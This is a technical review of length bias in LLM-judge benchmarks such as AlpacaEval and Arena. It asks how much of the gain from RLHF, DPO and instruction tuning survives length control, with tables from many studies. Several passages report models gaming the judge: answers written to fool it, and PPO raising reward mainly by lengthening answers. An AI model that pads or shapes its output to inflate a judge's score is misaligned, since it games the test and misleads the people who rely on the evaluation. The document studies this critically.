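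They conclude that developers can still manipulate the metric. The range is 0.31 in log-odds, somewhat less than what remained for GPT-4 Turbo in the gameability test and about half of what remained for Claude 2.1. The range also includes real changes in quality. In one of their examples, a user asks for help improving their handwriting. With a limit of 20 words, the model replies only that it would be happy to help, while with a limit of 80 it recommends a good pen, regular practice and relaxed fingers. A judge that prefers the second reply is judging correctly, and no correction for length should make the two equal.

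The researchers think many instructions have no correct length. Someone who asks about the tennis player Coco Gauff might want three sentences or three pages. They propose stating the desired length in the instruction, and built a version of AlpacaEval that adds a length to 802 of the 805 instructions and leaves out the three that already specified one.

1. GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large each answer the instruction. The shortest answer becomes the baseline, and its word count becomes the limit.
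2. The evaluated model gets the instruction with a request to answer in that many words or fewer.
3. If its answer exceeds the limit, it loses automatically.
4. Otherwise the judge compares the two answers in the usual way, without seeing the limit.

Padding an answer beyond the limit now guarantees a loss, and the test needs no regression to correct for length. But the score combines how well a model answers with how well it keeps to the limit, so the last column below divides each model's wins by the share of its answers that stayed within the limit.

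| Model | Answers over the limit | Win rate | Win rate within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 10.2% | 38.5% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 39.0% | 35.7% | 59% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 37.0% | 32.9% | 52% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 49.3% | 29.2% | 58% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 7.0% | 22.5% | 24% |

Llama 3 70B comes first because it stays within the length limits. Among answers that met the limit, GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo won more often than it did, though the comparison is rough because each model met the limit on a different set of instructions. The win rate is useful to someone who needs answers to fit on a phone screen, and the last column to someone who wants to know which model writes better answers.

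The design doesn't remove length bias either. The baseline's answer is exactly as long as the limit, so a valid answer can't be longer than the baseline's. A judge biased toward longer answers will therefore tend to mark down any model whose answers are well under the limit.

### Models that resemble the judge

The AlpacaEval leaderboard carries a warning that its judge may favour models fine-tuned on GPT-4's outputs. Length control can't fix this, because a model that has learned GPT-4's phrasing and structure keeps that advantage at any length, and the regression counts it as part of the model's strength.

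Dubois and colleagues also looked at whether judges favour their own answers. They repeated the evaluation with three judges, keeping GPT-4 Turbo as the baseline.

| Judge | Claude 3 Opus wins | Mistral Large wins | GPT-4 (June 2023) wins | GPT-3.5 Turbo wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40.4% | 32.7% | 30.2% | 19.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 43.3% | 28.2% | 20.5% | 16.7% |
| Mistral Large | 47.5% | 45.5% | 34.3% | 28.9% |

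All three judges ranked the models in the same order, and both Claude and Mistral Large preferred GPT-4 Turbo's answers to their own. But the margins varied with the judge. Mistral Large led the older GPT-4 by 2.5 points with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, by 7.7 with Claude, and by 11.2 with itself. We would expect this pattern if each judge slightly favored models from its own family. Two models with closer scores could swap ranks under a different judge.

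The experiment doesn't test the leaderboard's warning directly. A direct test would compare two versions of the same model, one trained on GPT-4's answers and the other on equally good answers from elsewhere. The metric can also be gamed, since answers written to fool the judge have received high length-controlled scores.

### Length adjustment in recent practice

Despite these problems, adjusting for length has become common. The best-known example is Arena, which publishes its text, vision, search and document leaderboards both with and without style control. Arena, then called LMArena, publicly released the code for these rankings as *Arena-Rank*, so outsiders can add or remove features and see what changes.

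The measured effect of length on Arena votes has been steady. In April 2025, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues) added emojis and emotional tone to the regression. Length had a coefficient of 0.238, close to the previous year's 0.249 and more than five times as large as any other feature's. LMArena (2025) also found fairly stable style coefficients in votes up to July of that year.

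The same correction doesn't suit every task. Arena's staff noticed that style affected votes on models that search the web differently than in ordinary chat. According to the site's *Leaderboard Changelog*, in August 2025 they made the version without style control the default for the search leaderboard while they studied the difference. In May 2026 they added terms for two other biases they had found in votes from a new kind of comparison inside ongoing chats. Voters there favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage when the earlier replies came from the same company's models.

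Scale AI's leaderboard also controls for length, along with markdown and loading time. With the length control alone, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 1st place to 4th and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 5th to 10th.

Length adjustment has also spread to tests that don't compare two answers. HealthBench, which OpenAI introduced in 2025, has 5,000 realistic conversations about health, and a grader checks each reply against criteria written by physicians. A longer reply can score higher even if the grader doesn't favor length, because a reply that covers more points has more chances to meet a criterion. A doctor's useful two-sentence answer might meet three criteria, while an exhaustive list meets six.

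LLMReference's *HealthBench*, a page of collected published results, ranks three models by length-adjusted scores, which range from 55.8 to 57.0. It attributes one of these scores to OpenAI's system card for the GPT-5.6 preview, and lists a raw score of 55.6 and an average reply of 1,764 characters for that model. The raw score is below all three adjusted scores, so the adjustment must have raised it. Apparently the method adds points for replies shorter than some reference length and subtracts them for longer ones.

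Such a score depends heavily on the reference length and the penalty per character. AlpacaEval at least estimates the effect of length from the judge's own preferences. To set a fixed penalty per character, someone has to decide how much a reader's time is worth, and two laboratories that choose different penalties will publish length-adjusted scores that can't be compared.

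## Lightly tuned and heavily tuned models at equal length

Length control lowers some models' scores and raises others', so it can narrow the gap between two models or widen it. The surviving share measures the change. For models A and B,

surviving share = (A's score − B's score, after length control) / (A's score − B's score, before it)

A share of 100% means the gap stayed the same, 0% means it vanished, and more than 100% means it grew. The scores can be win rates in per cent or their log-odds, and the choice can completely change the answer. Here are two pairs from AlpacaEval's March 2024 leaderboard.

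| Pair | Raw win rates | Length-controlled | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snorkel's model, Mistral Medium | 34.9%, 21.9% | 30.0%, 28.6% | 13.0 to 1.4 | 0.65 to 0.07 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023), Alpaca 7B | 15.8%, 2.6% | 30.2%, 5.9% | 13.2 to 24.3 | 1.95 to 1.93 |

Snorkel trained its model by applying DPO to Mistral 7B, a small open model. The leaderboard entry also uses best-of-16 sampling, in which the model writes 16 answers to each instruction and a reward model picks one. Length control removes about nine-tenths of the entry's lead over Mistral Medium on either scale.

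After the length correction, the surviving share of GPT-4's lead over Alpaca is 184% in percentage points but 99% in log-odds. Both models write much shorter answers than the baseline, and the correction raised both win rates by about 0.85 in log-odds. That increase adds 14.4 percentage points to GPT-4's win rate and only 3.3 to Alpaca's, because the same change in log-odds produces a smaller change in percentage points when a win rate is close to zero. Log-odds are the safer scale when one of the models is very weak, so the shares below are in log-odds unless marked otherwise.

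Neither pair isolates the effect of tuning. Mistral Medium is not a version of Mistral 7B, and GPT-4 had far more pretraining than the small LLaMA model behind Alpaca, so any gap that remains at equal length may come from pretraining. Isolating the effect of tuning requires two models that start from the same base model.

### Which models lost rank

Length control lowered three models by eight places each: Snorkel's and Contextual AI's versions of Mistral 7B, and a version of Yi 34B Chat. These were the only models in the leaderboard's top 15 that were wordier than the baseline. Mistral Large rose ten places and Claude 2 rose nine.

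Dubois and colleagues attribute the gains to the shorter answers that proprietary models often write. They report that open models trained with RLHF lost the most.

Length explains the pattern better than openness does. Qwen1.5 72B Chat, whose weights are public, wrote answers averaging 1,549 characters and gained five places. Guanaco 13B, an open model with instruction tuning but no preference tuning, lost 12 places, the most of the 20 systems listed. Its win rate fell only from 3.5% to 3.0%, but scores near the bottom are so close together that half a percentage point can move a system many places.

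Developers may also have ended up with long answers without trying to exploit the judge. All three long-winded models in the top 15 have names that include PairRM, a reward model that compares candidate answers. When Hu and colleagues ran ten common reward models on GPT-4's answers, the scores fell consistently from the detailed answers to the concise ones. A developer who uses such a model to pick the best answer will tend to get a long one.

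### A thousand long examples

Light tuning can also produce long answers. In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) used a very simple method. They trained a base model on the 1,000 examples with the longest answers from Alpaca's 52,000 training examples. They compared the result with models trained on the full set or on LIMA, a collection of 1,000 examples that other researchers had selected or written by hand.

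GPT-3.5 Turbo also produced a refined version of the examples by criticizing each long answer and then writing a better one. Some models were also trained with NEFTune, which adds random noise to the model's inputs during training. All the models in the table started from Llama 2 7B. The win rates are raw, and the lengths are in characters.

| Training | Instruction examples | Preference examples | Win rate | Average length |
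|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Alpaca set | 52,000 | None | 2.74% | 586 |
| LIMA | 1,000 | None | 2.74% | 1,360 |
| Longest Alpaca examples | 1,000 | None | 3.16% | 1,810 |
| Meta's Llama 2 Chat | 27,000 | 3 million | 4.96% | 1,479 |
| Longest examples, refined, with NEFTune | 1,000 | None | 7.88% | 1,801 |
| Tülu 2 with DPO | 326,000 | 64,000 | 8.20% | 1,663 |

Two of the models trained on 1,000 examples write responses of almost the same average length, yet one wins 7.88% of the time and the other 3.16%, so length can't explain the difference. The LIMA model's responses are more than twice as long as those of the model trained on the full Alpaca set, but the two models have the same win rate.

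The lightly tuned model in the fifth row also comes within sampling error of Tülu 2, which was tuned on over 300 times as many instruction examples and then with DPO. The lightly tuned model's answers are only 8% longer. This is the study's best evidence that a small amount of tuning can score as well with a judge as a large amount. Calling the amount "small" is a little misleading, though, because the model learned from refined examples written by GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much stronger assistant.

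The refinement may also have taught a style that judges like. The prompt suggested that GPT-3.5 Turbo add bullet points and adjust the level of detail, and judges often favour formatted answers whatever their length. Because the answers were equally long, length does not explain the jump from 3.16% to 7.88%, but style, which is also superficial, still could.

Zhao and colleagues then let their best model write up to 4,096 tokens instead of 2,048. The average answer grew from 1,801 characters to 2,478, and the win rate went from 7.88% to 7.83%. They concluded that length alone does not significantly influence the results. That conclusion is too strong, because raising the limit only changes answers that had already hit it. At about four characters a token, the whole increase could come from fewer than a tenth of the answers running on to the new limit. The test shows that making a few very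 long answers even longer did not raise the win rate, but not what happens when an ordinary answer grows from 600 characters to 1,800.

Their other experiments are more convincing. With Mistral 7B as the base model, they used prompts to make the answers similar in length, for instance by asking the model trained on the full Alpaca set for a certain number of paragraphs. Its answers then averaged 197 tokens, compared with 184 for the model trained on the longest examples, but GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 both still preferred the latter's answers. They got the same result with Llama 2 7B when they prevented the models from ending an answer before the 150th token. That test is less fair, because a model forced to continue after finishing its answer will probably write filler.

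People also preferred the model trained on the longest examples, in 71% of 425 comparisons with the model trained on the full set. The researchers told them to ignore length, but the answers differed in length, and people may not be able to ignore it.

The refined model's answers got shorter over most of its training while its win rate kept rising. If the model had only been learning to write more, its answers would have gotten longer.

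### How much of RLHF's gain is length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) tuned versions of LLaMA 7B on preferences with PPO, the usual RLHF algorithm. They used three sets of preferences: human judgments of answers to general questions (WebGPT), votes on technical answers (Stack), and artificial preferences between conversational replies (RLCD).

To separate length from everything else, they sorted the answers into groups 20 tokens wide and compared rewards within each group:

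non-length gain = Σ_k w_k × (average reward in group k after PPO − average reward in group k before PPO)

Here w_k is the share of all answers that fall in group k. The non-length gain divided by the total gain in reward closely resembles a surviving share, but it is based on the reward model's scores rather than a judge's verdicts.

The share of the reward gain that remained at equal length was 2% for WebGPT, 27% for RLCD and 53% for Stack. On WebGPT, PPO therefore raised the reward almost entirely by making answers longer. The 2% is uncertain because the average answer grew from 100 tokens to 230, which left few length groups with many answers from both models. Singhal and colleagues repeated the analysis with a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model, which kept the lengths closer together. The share rose to 15%, which is still very low.

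They also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewards nothing but length:

reward = 1 − | n / L − 1 |

where n is the answer's length in tokens and L is a target, such as 156 tokens for WebGPT. An answer of exactly the target length gets a reward of 1. The win rates below are against the starting model, according to AlpacaFarm's simulated judges, with average lengths in tokens.

| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
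|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50% (100) | 50% (203) | 50% (59) |
| PPO with the reward model | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO with the length formula | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Longest of eight answers from the starting model | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

The formula doesn't measure accuracy or helpfulness, yet it did about as well as a reward model trained on thousands of preferences. This reflects poorly on the reward models, but it doesn't show that the judges rewarded only length.

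On WebGPT, training with the length formula made answers only 18 tokens longer on average, and they won 56% of the time. Picking the longest of eight answers made them 41 tokens longer, but they won only 48%. The same thing happened on RLCD, so training for length must have changed something else. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for straying from the starting model discourages repetitive padding, so the model has to reach the target length by being more descriptive. When they removed the penalty, the RLCD answers grew to 163 tokens and the win rate fell from 64% to 51%.

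Preference tuning can improve a model while shortening its answers. In one experiment on Stack, researchers removed preference pairs until the preferred answer was longer as often as it was shorter, and by matching amounts, then trained a new reward model on the rest. PPO with this reward model produced answers of 148 tokens, compared with the starting model's 203, and these beat the ordinary PPO model's answers 57% of the time. The same treatment on RLCD, however, produced a model that won only 44% of the time against ordinary PPO.

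These findings come from one small model from early 2023 and reward models that were often wrong. The standard reward model for WebGPT agreed with the human preference only 61.5% of the time, while always choosing the longer answer agreed 55.7% of the time. A language model trained with a reward model that has learned little besides length will learn little else from it.

### Taking length out of DPO

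DPO lengthens answers too. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on human preferences between dialogue replies and between summaries. The preferred replies were only slightly longer than the rejected ones (79.6 tokens against 75.7), but the trained models wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data.

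Their remedy adds one term to the DPO loss for each preference pair:

loss = −ln logistic( β × (r_w − r_l) + α × (n_w − n_l) )

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| r_w, r_l | How much likelier the preferred and the rejected answer have become since the start of training, as logarithms of ratios |
| n_w, n_l | Lengths of the preferred and the rejected answer, in tokens |
| β | How strongly training holds the model near its starting point |
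| α | Strength of the length correction; zero gives ordinary DPO |

Suppose the preferred answer is 50 tokens shorter than the rejected one, and α is 0.01. The new term is −0.5, which raises the loss, so the model learns more from this pair. If the preferred answer is 50 tokens longer, the term is +0.5 and the model learns less from the pair. The correction gives more weight to pairs in which people chose the shorter answer, since a preference for longer answers can't explain that choice.

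The corrected models wrote much shorter answers than ordinary DPO models. GPT-4 rated their answers slightly higher on dialogue and slightly lower on summaries, but neither difference was statistically significant. If GPT-4 favours longer answers, a similar win rate with shorter ones suggests that the answers had improved in other ways.

Park and colleagues also report improvements of close to 20% on dialogue and 15% on summaries at matched length. These figures need some care because, to find ordinary DPO models with equally short answers, the researchers had to use a much higher β, which keeps a model close to where it started. They were therefore comparing a model free to change in every way except length with one that could hardly change at all.

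A later replication in *SimPO* (2024), a paper that introduces another preference-tuning method, found smaller benefits. Across four starting models, the correction changed the length-controlled win rate by between −0.6 and +2.3 points compared with ordinary DPO.

SimPO instead scores an answer by its average log-probability per token, so an answer can't gain or lose just by having more tokens. Without that averaging, the model trained from Mistral 7B Instruct wrote long, repetitive text, and its length-controlled win rate fell from 32.1% to 19.1%. *RainbowPO* (Zhao, Winata and colleagues, 2024) applied the same idea to DPO, and the average answer shrank from 2,169 characters to 1,942. The raw win rate stayed at about 42%, while the length-controlled win rate rose from 41.9% to 44.3%. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) changes the loss in another way and reports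 better results with answers 10% to 40% shorter. Much of the extra length from ordinary DPO seems unnecessary.

### Surviving shares for DPO

These experiments show that preference tuning can work without adding much length. They don't show how much of the gain from ordinary preference tuning remains under length control. Measuring that requires scores from before and after tuning, both with and without the control.

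Hu and colleagues compared instruction-tuned versions of Tülu 2, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, with versions that also had DPO. They tested both first against AlpacaEval's ordinary baseline and then against AdapAlpaca's references of similar length.

| Size | Ordinary baseline, before and after DPO | References of similar length | Share, in points | Share, in log-odds |
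|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 3.60%, 8.33% | 5.84%, 9.04% | 68% | 53% |
| 13B | 4.35%, 10.82% | 8.07%, 13.17% | 79% | 56% |
| 70B | 7.34%, 15.67% | 10.94%, 17.90% | 84% | 67% |

DPO lengthened the average answer by about 40%, from 204 words to 283 in the smallest model. When answers were matched for length, half to two-thirds of its gain remained, measured in log-odds. The matching is coarse, so those figures probably still include a little of the length advantage.

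*SimPO* reports raw and length-controlled win rates from AlpacaEval 2.0 for several preference-tuning methods. Models trained with one of these methods, CPO, produced answers about 50% longer than those trained with SimPO. The first two starting models below are base models that the researchers instruction-tuned themselves, and the others are the developers' own finished assistants.

| Starting model and method | Raw, before and after | Length-controlled | Share, in points | Share, in log-odds |
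|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, DPO | 6.2%, 12.5% | 8.4%, 15.1% | 106% | 86% |
| Llama 3 8B, DPO | 4.6%, 15.5% | 6.2%, 18.2% | 110% | 91% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, DPO | 14.7%, 24.9% | 17.1%, 26.8% | 95% | 88% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, DPO | 25.3%, 37.9% | 26.0%, 40.3% | 113% | 111% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, CPO | 14.7%, 28.8% | 17.1%, 23.8% | 48% | 49% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, CPO | 25.3%, 32.2% | 26.0%, 28.9% | 42% | 43% |

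When both methods start from Mistral 7B Instruct, CPO beats DPO by four points on the raw scores but loses by three at equal length. Controlling for length removes more than half of CPO's gain and very little of DPO's. The ranking can also reverse between better-known methods. In *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026), DPO on Llama 3 8B scores 39.5% to SimPO's 37.7% before length control, and 41.8% to SimPO's 44.0% after it.

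The method of length control may help explain why more of DPO's gain survives here than in Tülu 2. In another experiment, Hu and colleagues scored two sets of answers written by GPT-4 Turbo, one concise and the other from a prompt asking for detail, relevance and logic. The raw win rates were 16.0% and 70.2%. AlpacaEval's regression changed them to 35.2% and 49.4%, a surviving share of 23%. Comparing the same answers with references of similar length gave win rates of 28.4% and 57.8%, a surviving share of 49%.

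That makes the contrast with Tülu 2 more surprising, because the regression was the harsher method in that experiment and the more lenient one here. The more likely explanation is that the DPO models in *SimPO* didn't lengthen their answers as much. The length-controlled scores are higher than the raw ones both before and after DPO, as one would expect if the answers were shorter than the baseline's and so had little length advantage to remove.

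The surviving share is unreliable when the gains are small. *AlphaDPO* (2024) also applied DPO to a 7-billion-parameter Mistral Instruct model, but the model's raw win rate rose only from 15.4% to 17.9% and its length-controlled one from 19.0% to 20.3%, for a surviving share of 46%. The scores in *RainbowPO* have standard errors of around 1.5 points for raw win rates and 0.8 for length-controlled ones, so a gain of one or two points could easily be noise, and dividing one such gain by another makes the result even less reliable.

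Clerical errors can also change the estimate of how much of a gain survives length control. For Google's Gemma 2 9B after DPO, *AlphaDPO* gives a raw win rate of 66.9% and a length-controlled one of 70.4%, while *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* gives the same two numbers swapped. *AlphaDPO* gives the starting model's scores as 36.5% raw and 48.7% length-controlled. Relative to those scores, 73% of the gain in log-odds survives with *AlphaDPO*'s order and 53% with the other. *AlphaDPO*'s order is more plausible, because the model's answers average 1,900 characters, slightly less than the baseline's, and length control usually raises the win rates of such models.

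### Results after each stage of training

Developers of fully open models now publish scores after every stage of tuning. The most detailed recent example is *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute's report on its latest family of models. At each size, all the stages build on the same base model. The last stage uses reinforcement learning (RL), with rewards from a language-model judge and from automatic checks of mathematics, code and instruction-following. The scores discussed here are length-controlled win rates.

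| Model | After instruction tuning | After DPO | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 21.8% | 43.3% | 40.9% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct | 42.2% | 69.7% | 59.8% |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 43.9% | 50.6% | 52.1% |

DPO raises the length-controlled win rates of both Instruct models by more than 20 points, or about 1.0 to 1.1 in log-odds. That is more than DPO's length-controlled gain for three of the four starting models in *SimPO*. The tables don't include raw win rates, so readers can't calculate what share of the raw gain remains after length control. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on the previous model family, also uses the length-controlled win rate as its AlpacaEval metric. This practice is good for comparing models but hides how much the correction changed the results.

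The developers noticed that preference data often encourages long answers, so they took steps to promote brevity in the data for the Instruct models. The gain is therefore unlikely to come from wordiness that the regression failed to remove. Imitation of a stronger model is a more likely explanation. Many of the preferred answers came from Qwen3 32B, and the rejected ones from a version of Qwen3 with about a fiftieth of the parameters. The larger Olmo model rose from 42.2% to 69.7% on the same test, close to the 67.9% that Qwen3 32B scores without its reasoning mode.

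A model's score depends on more than the amount of tuning. The 7B Instruct model reached 21.8% after instruction tuning on about 2.2 million prompts, and DPO then nearly doubled that score with about 260,000 prompts. The kind of data also makes a big difference. In trial runs on the older OLMo 2, a mixture of 100,000 instruction examples gave an AlpacaEval score of 5.8. Adding examples of code, mathematics, science or safety left the score between 5.4 and 6.8, while adding real conversations from the WildChat collection raised it to 19.2, probably because they resemble AlpacaEval's instructions.

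Heavier tuning can also lower the score. The final RL stage lowered the 32B Instruct model's AlpacaEval score by about ten points but raised its score on the 2025 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, from 23.3% to 57.9%. With earlier recipes, by contrast, models such as Tülu 2 did well on AlpacaEval but lagged in mathematics and in following precise instructions, according to *Tulu 3* (2024). Length control doesn't remove this mismatch, because comparing everyday answers of equal length still reveals very little about whether a model can solve a hard equation.

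## Base and instruction-tuned models at equal length

Preference tuning usually starts from a model that already follows instructions, but the strongest claims that tuning adds little are about all the tuning that turns a base model into an assistant. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) argued that this tuning mainly teaches a model the style of an assistant, while the knowledge in its answers comes from the original training on text. To test this, they wrote URIAL, a prompt that gets a base model to answer like an assistant without any tuning.

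### Three examples in the prompt

The URIAL prompt describes a helpful, honest and harmless assistant and then gives three questions with answers. The questions are about renewable energy, how a detective can get a confession without violating the suspect's rights, and how to torture a friend who stole money. Lin and colleagues wrote the answers in ChatGPT's style, with a friendly opening, a detailed list where it suits the question, and a short summary. The user's question comes last, and the base model continues the text. The text before the user's question is 1,011 tokens long.

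GPT-4 scored answers to 800 ordinary instructions, about half of them from AlpacaEval, on a scale of 1 to 5 for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement. The table shows the average of these five scores. It leaves out a separate safety score, on which base models with a plain prompt did very badly.

| Model | Average score | Average length, in words |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, plain prompt | 3.16 | 162 |
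| Llama 2 7B, URIAL | 4.34 | 200 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 4.36 | 247 |
| Mistral 7B, URIAL | 4.58 | 186 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 4.38 | 155 |
| Llama 2 70B, plain prompt | 3.70 | 167 |
| Llama 2 70B, URIAL | 4.69 | 171 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 4.60 | 258 |

Lin and colleagues did not control for length. They knew that judges may favor longer answers, so they had GPT-4 score each quality separately and explain every score. The separate scores and explanations show readers the stated reasons for GPT-4's ratings, but a long answer can still score higher for depth, and perhaps for the other qualities too.

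Even so, longer answers can't explain all of URIAL's results. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, URIAL raised the score by a full point while making the answers only 3% longer. Those answers were also a third shorter than the ones from Meta's tuned chat model, which scored slightly lower even though a preference for long answers would have helped it. The Mistral result is less clear, because the URIAL answers were 20% longer than those of the tuned model they beat.

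A bigger problem is that good models score close to the top of the scale. GPT-4's answers averaged 4.77, and Llama 2 70B with three examples came within 0.08 points of that. Because the scale barely separates these two models, it can't show much about what tuning adds to a good model.

In *How Far Can In-Context Alignment Go?*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) tested which parts of the URIAL prompt matter, using GPT-4o as the judge. Every version with the three examples beat every version without them, even when a 7-billion-parameter model with examples was compared with a 70-billion-parameter model without them. Adding the examples often made the answers longer too, by 86% in one comparison with the largest model. But the examples did more than lengthen the answers. For the smallest model, two versions of the prompt produced answers within 6% of each other in length, and the version with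 examples scored 4.34, against 3.25 for the version without.

### The evidence from individual tokens

Lin and colleagues' other argument doesn't depend on a judge. They took answers written by Llama 2 Chat and, at each token, checked what the base model would have written next. The base model ranked the same token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time. The tokens where the two models differed were mostly greetings, transitions such as "However", and safety warnings.

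Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, point out a weakness in this argument. A weak chess engine might choose the same move as a strong one 95% of the time, but the other 5% could still be very hard to find. The test is also easy for the base model because at every step it continues text the tuned model has written, so it never has to recover from its own mistakes.

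### Training on answers without questions

Hewitt and colleagues did control for length. They trained Llama 2 7B on LIMA's 1,030 pairs of instructions and answers, and used the resulting model instead of GPT-4 Turbo as the AlpacaEval baseline. They compared it with versions of the same base model that had less suitable fine-tuning or none. In this set-up, a 50% win rate means a model is as good as an ordinary instruction-tuned one. They repeated most of the experiments with OLMo 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute.

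| What the base model was given | Llama 2 7B | OLMo 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| LIMA's answers, without the instructions | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| Maths word problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |
| Three hand-written rules | 24.4% | Not tested |

These length-controlled win rates show a very large gap between a base model and an instruction-tuned one, and show that many different treatments can close much of it.

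In the second row, the model was trained only on answers, without the questions. This "response tuning" closed 93% of the gap in log-odds for Llama 2 and 92% for OLMo. Hewitt and colleagues suspected that base models can already match answers to questions but rarely produce text that looks like an answer. To check, they compared the probability a model gave to the right answer for an instruction with the probability it gave to an answer to some other instruction. The base version of Llama 2 gave the right answer the higher probability 80.4% of the time, and the instruction-tuned version did so 77.4% of the time.

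They also ruled out two simpler explanations. The format labeled the speakers "user" and "assistant", which might have helped the model work out what to do, but replacing the labels with "A" and "B" lowered the win rate only to 41.8%. About a tenth of LIMA's answers begin by restating the question, so the model might have learned from them how answers relate to questions. After GPT-4 rewrote those answers, the response-tuned OLMo still won 43.3% of the time.

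The results from the narrow training sets are more surprising. A model trained only on maths problems could explain how US states got their names, though many of its answers ended with four hash signs and a number, as the solutions in its training data do. Only the model trained on chess games failed, answering almost every request with a list of moves.

The opponent in all these comparisons is a weak assistant. In *Long Is More for Alignment*, a Llama 2 7B trained on LIMA beat GPT-4 Turbo only a little more than half as often as Meta's chat version did. Response tuning therefore brings a base model close to a lightly tuned one, which still performs noticeably worse than a heavily tuned one.

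### Three rules and no training

If so many kinds of training work, the change they make may be simple. Hewitt and colleagues tested this by writing the change out by hand. At each step, their program adjusts the base model's probability for every token w, given the text x so far:

p_adjusted(w | x) = p_base(w | x) × e^r(w, x) / Z(x)

Here r is the total score that the three rules give the token, and Z rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. A score of 1 multiplies a token's weight by about 2.7, and a score of −1 divides it by the same amount.

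1. The token that ends the answer gets a score of 15 × n/250, where n is the number of tokens written so far.
2. Fifteen tokens get a fixed score. Words such as "I", "We" and "should", which the base model tended to use when it wrongly refused to answer, get between −3 and −6. So do symbols that it copied from the prompt's formatting. Line breaks, bullet and heading symbols, and the exclamation mark get +1.
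3. Every token that has already appeared in the answer gets −1.5, which divides its weight by about 4.5.

If the base model gave ending the answer a 0.1% probability at every token, the first rule alone would raise that probability to 2% after 50 tokens, 29% after 100, and 89% after 150. In practice, all the answers ended before 250 tokens.

With all three rules, the base model's win rate rose from 2.4% to 24.4%, as high as the best result from narrow training. Hewitt and colleagues then removed one rule at a time. The win rate fell to 16.3% without the changes to the fifteen tokens, to 14.3% without the penalty on repetition, and to 10.4% without the rule about ending.

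The rule that acts directly on length made the biggest difference to a score that is supposed to hold length fixed. Removing it reduced the total gain of 2.57 in log-odds by 1.02. The correction may still have worked. According to Lin and colleagues, untuned models often repeat the question or make up new ones, so a base model that fails to stop can spoil a decent answer by continuing. Ending sooner makes such an answer better as well as shorter. But the regression may also have mishandled the lengths, and Hewitt and colleagues don't report the raw win rates or average lengths that would help to separate the two explanations.

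Some of the second rule's benefit may come from formatting, because the rule makes bullets, headings and line breaks more likely, and judges often favour those regardless of the response's length. Without the rule, the win rate was still almost seven times the base model's.

The rules are simple, but Hewitt and colleagues put some work into finding them, adjusting them by hand on 56 practice instructions. They don't claim that the result is a good assistant, and they consider only one of the three sample answers they print, an explanation of kickball, really good.

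### How much of the gap ten examples close

GPT-4 Turbo, the usual AlpacaEval baseline, is a much harder opponent. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, who also wrote *Long Is More for Alignment*, compared two base models with it in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024). They put 0 to 50 examples in the prompt, drawn at random from the SkillMix collection. These are the length-controlled win rates.

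| Examples in the prompt | Mistral 7B v0.2 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.92% | 2.99% |
| 1 | 11.98% | 8.66% |
| 3 | 12.50% | 11.56% |
| 10 | 14.86% | 15.11% |
| 20 | 13.20% | 15.18% |
| 50 | 13.80% | 15.49% |

A single example produces most of the improvement, and using more than ten adds almost nothing. For comparison, Klu's July 2024 copy of the leaderboard lists length-controlled win rates of 10.4% for Google's instruction-tuned Gemma 7B and 9.2% for Vicuna 13B, an early open assistant. An untuned model with ten good examples can therefore score higher than some instruction-tuned models.

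Zhao and colleagues don't report length-controlled scores for the official instruct versions of their two models, but other studies do. *SimPO* gives Mistral 7B Instruct 17.1% and *AlphaDPO* gives it 19.0%. In log-odds, the untuned model is at −3.50, the same model with ten examples is at −1.75, and the official model is at −1.58 if its score is 17.1%. The share of the gap that the examples close is then

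(−1.75 + 3.50) / (−1.58 + 3.50) = 91%

With the 19.0% score it is 86%. In percentage points the shares are lower, at 84% and 74%.

The answer for Llama is less certain. Wizwand's page of collected results, *Chat on AlpacaEval Length Controlled (test)* (2026), lists a version of Llama 3.1 8B at 24.1%. This is probably the instruct version, since the untuned model scores much lower. If so, ten examples close about 75% of the gap. The figure is 72% if we instead use the 26.0% that *SimPO* reports for the slightly older Llama 3 8B Instruct.

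These shares are rough because they combine results from different research groups, and the starting point is especially uncertain. In *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*, Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested the same untuned Llama 3.1 8B with a plain question-and-answer prompt and got 0.88% instead of 2.99%. The difference is only two percentage points, but in log-odds it is 1.24, about half the distance between the untuned model and the official one. Starting from 0.88% would raise Llama's share from 75% to 84%.

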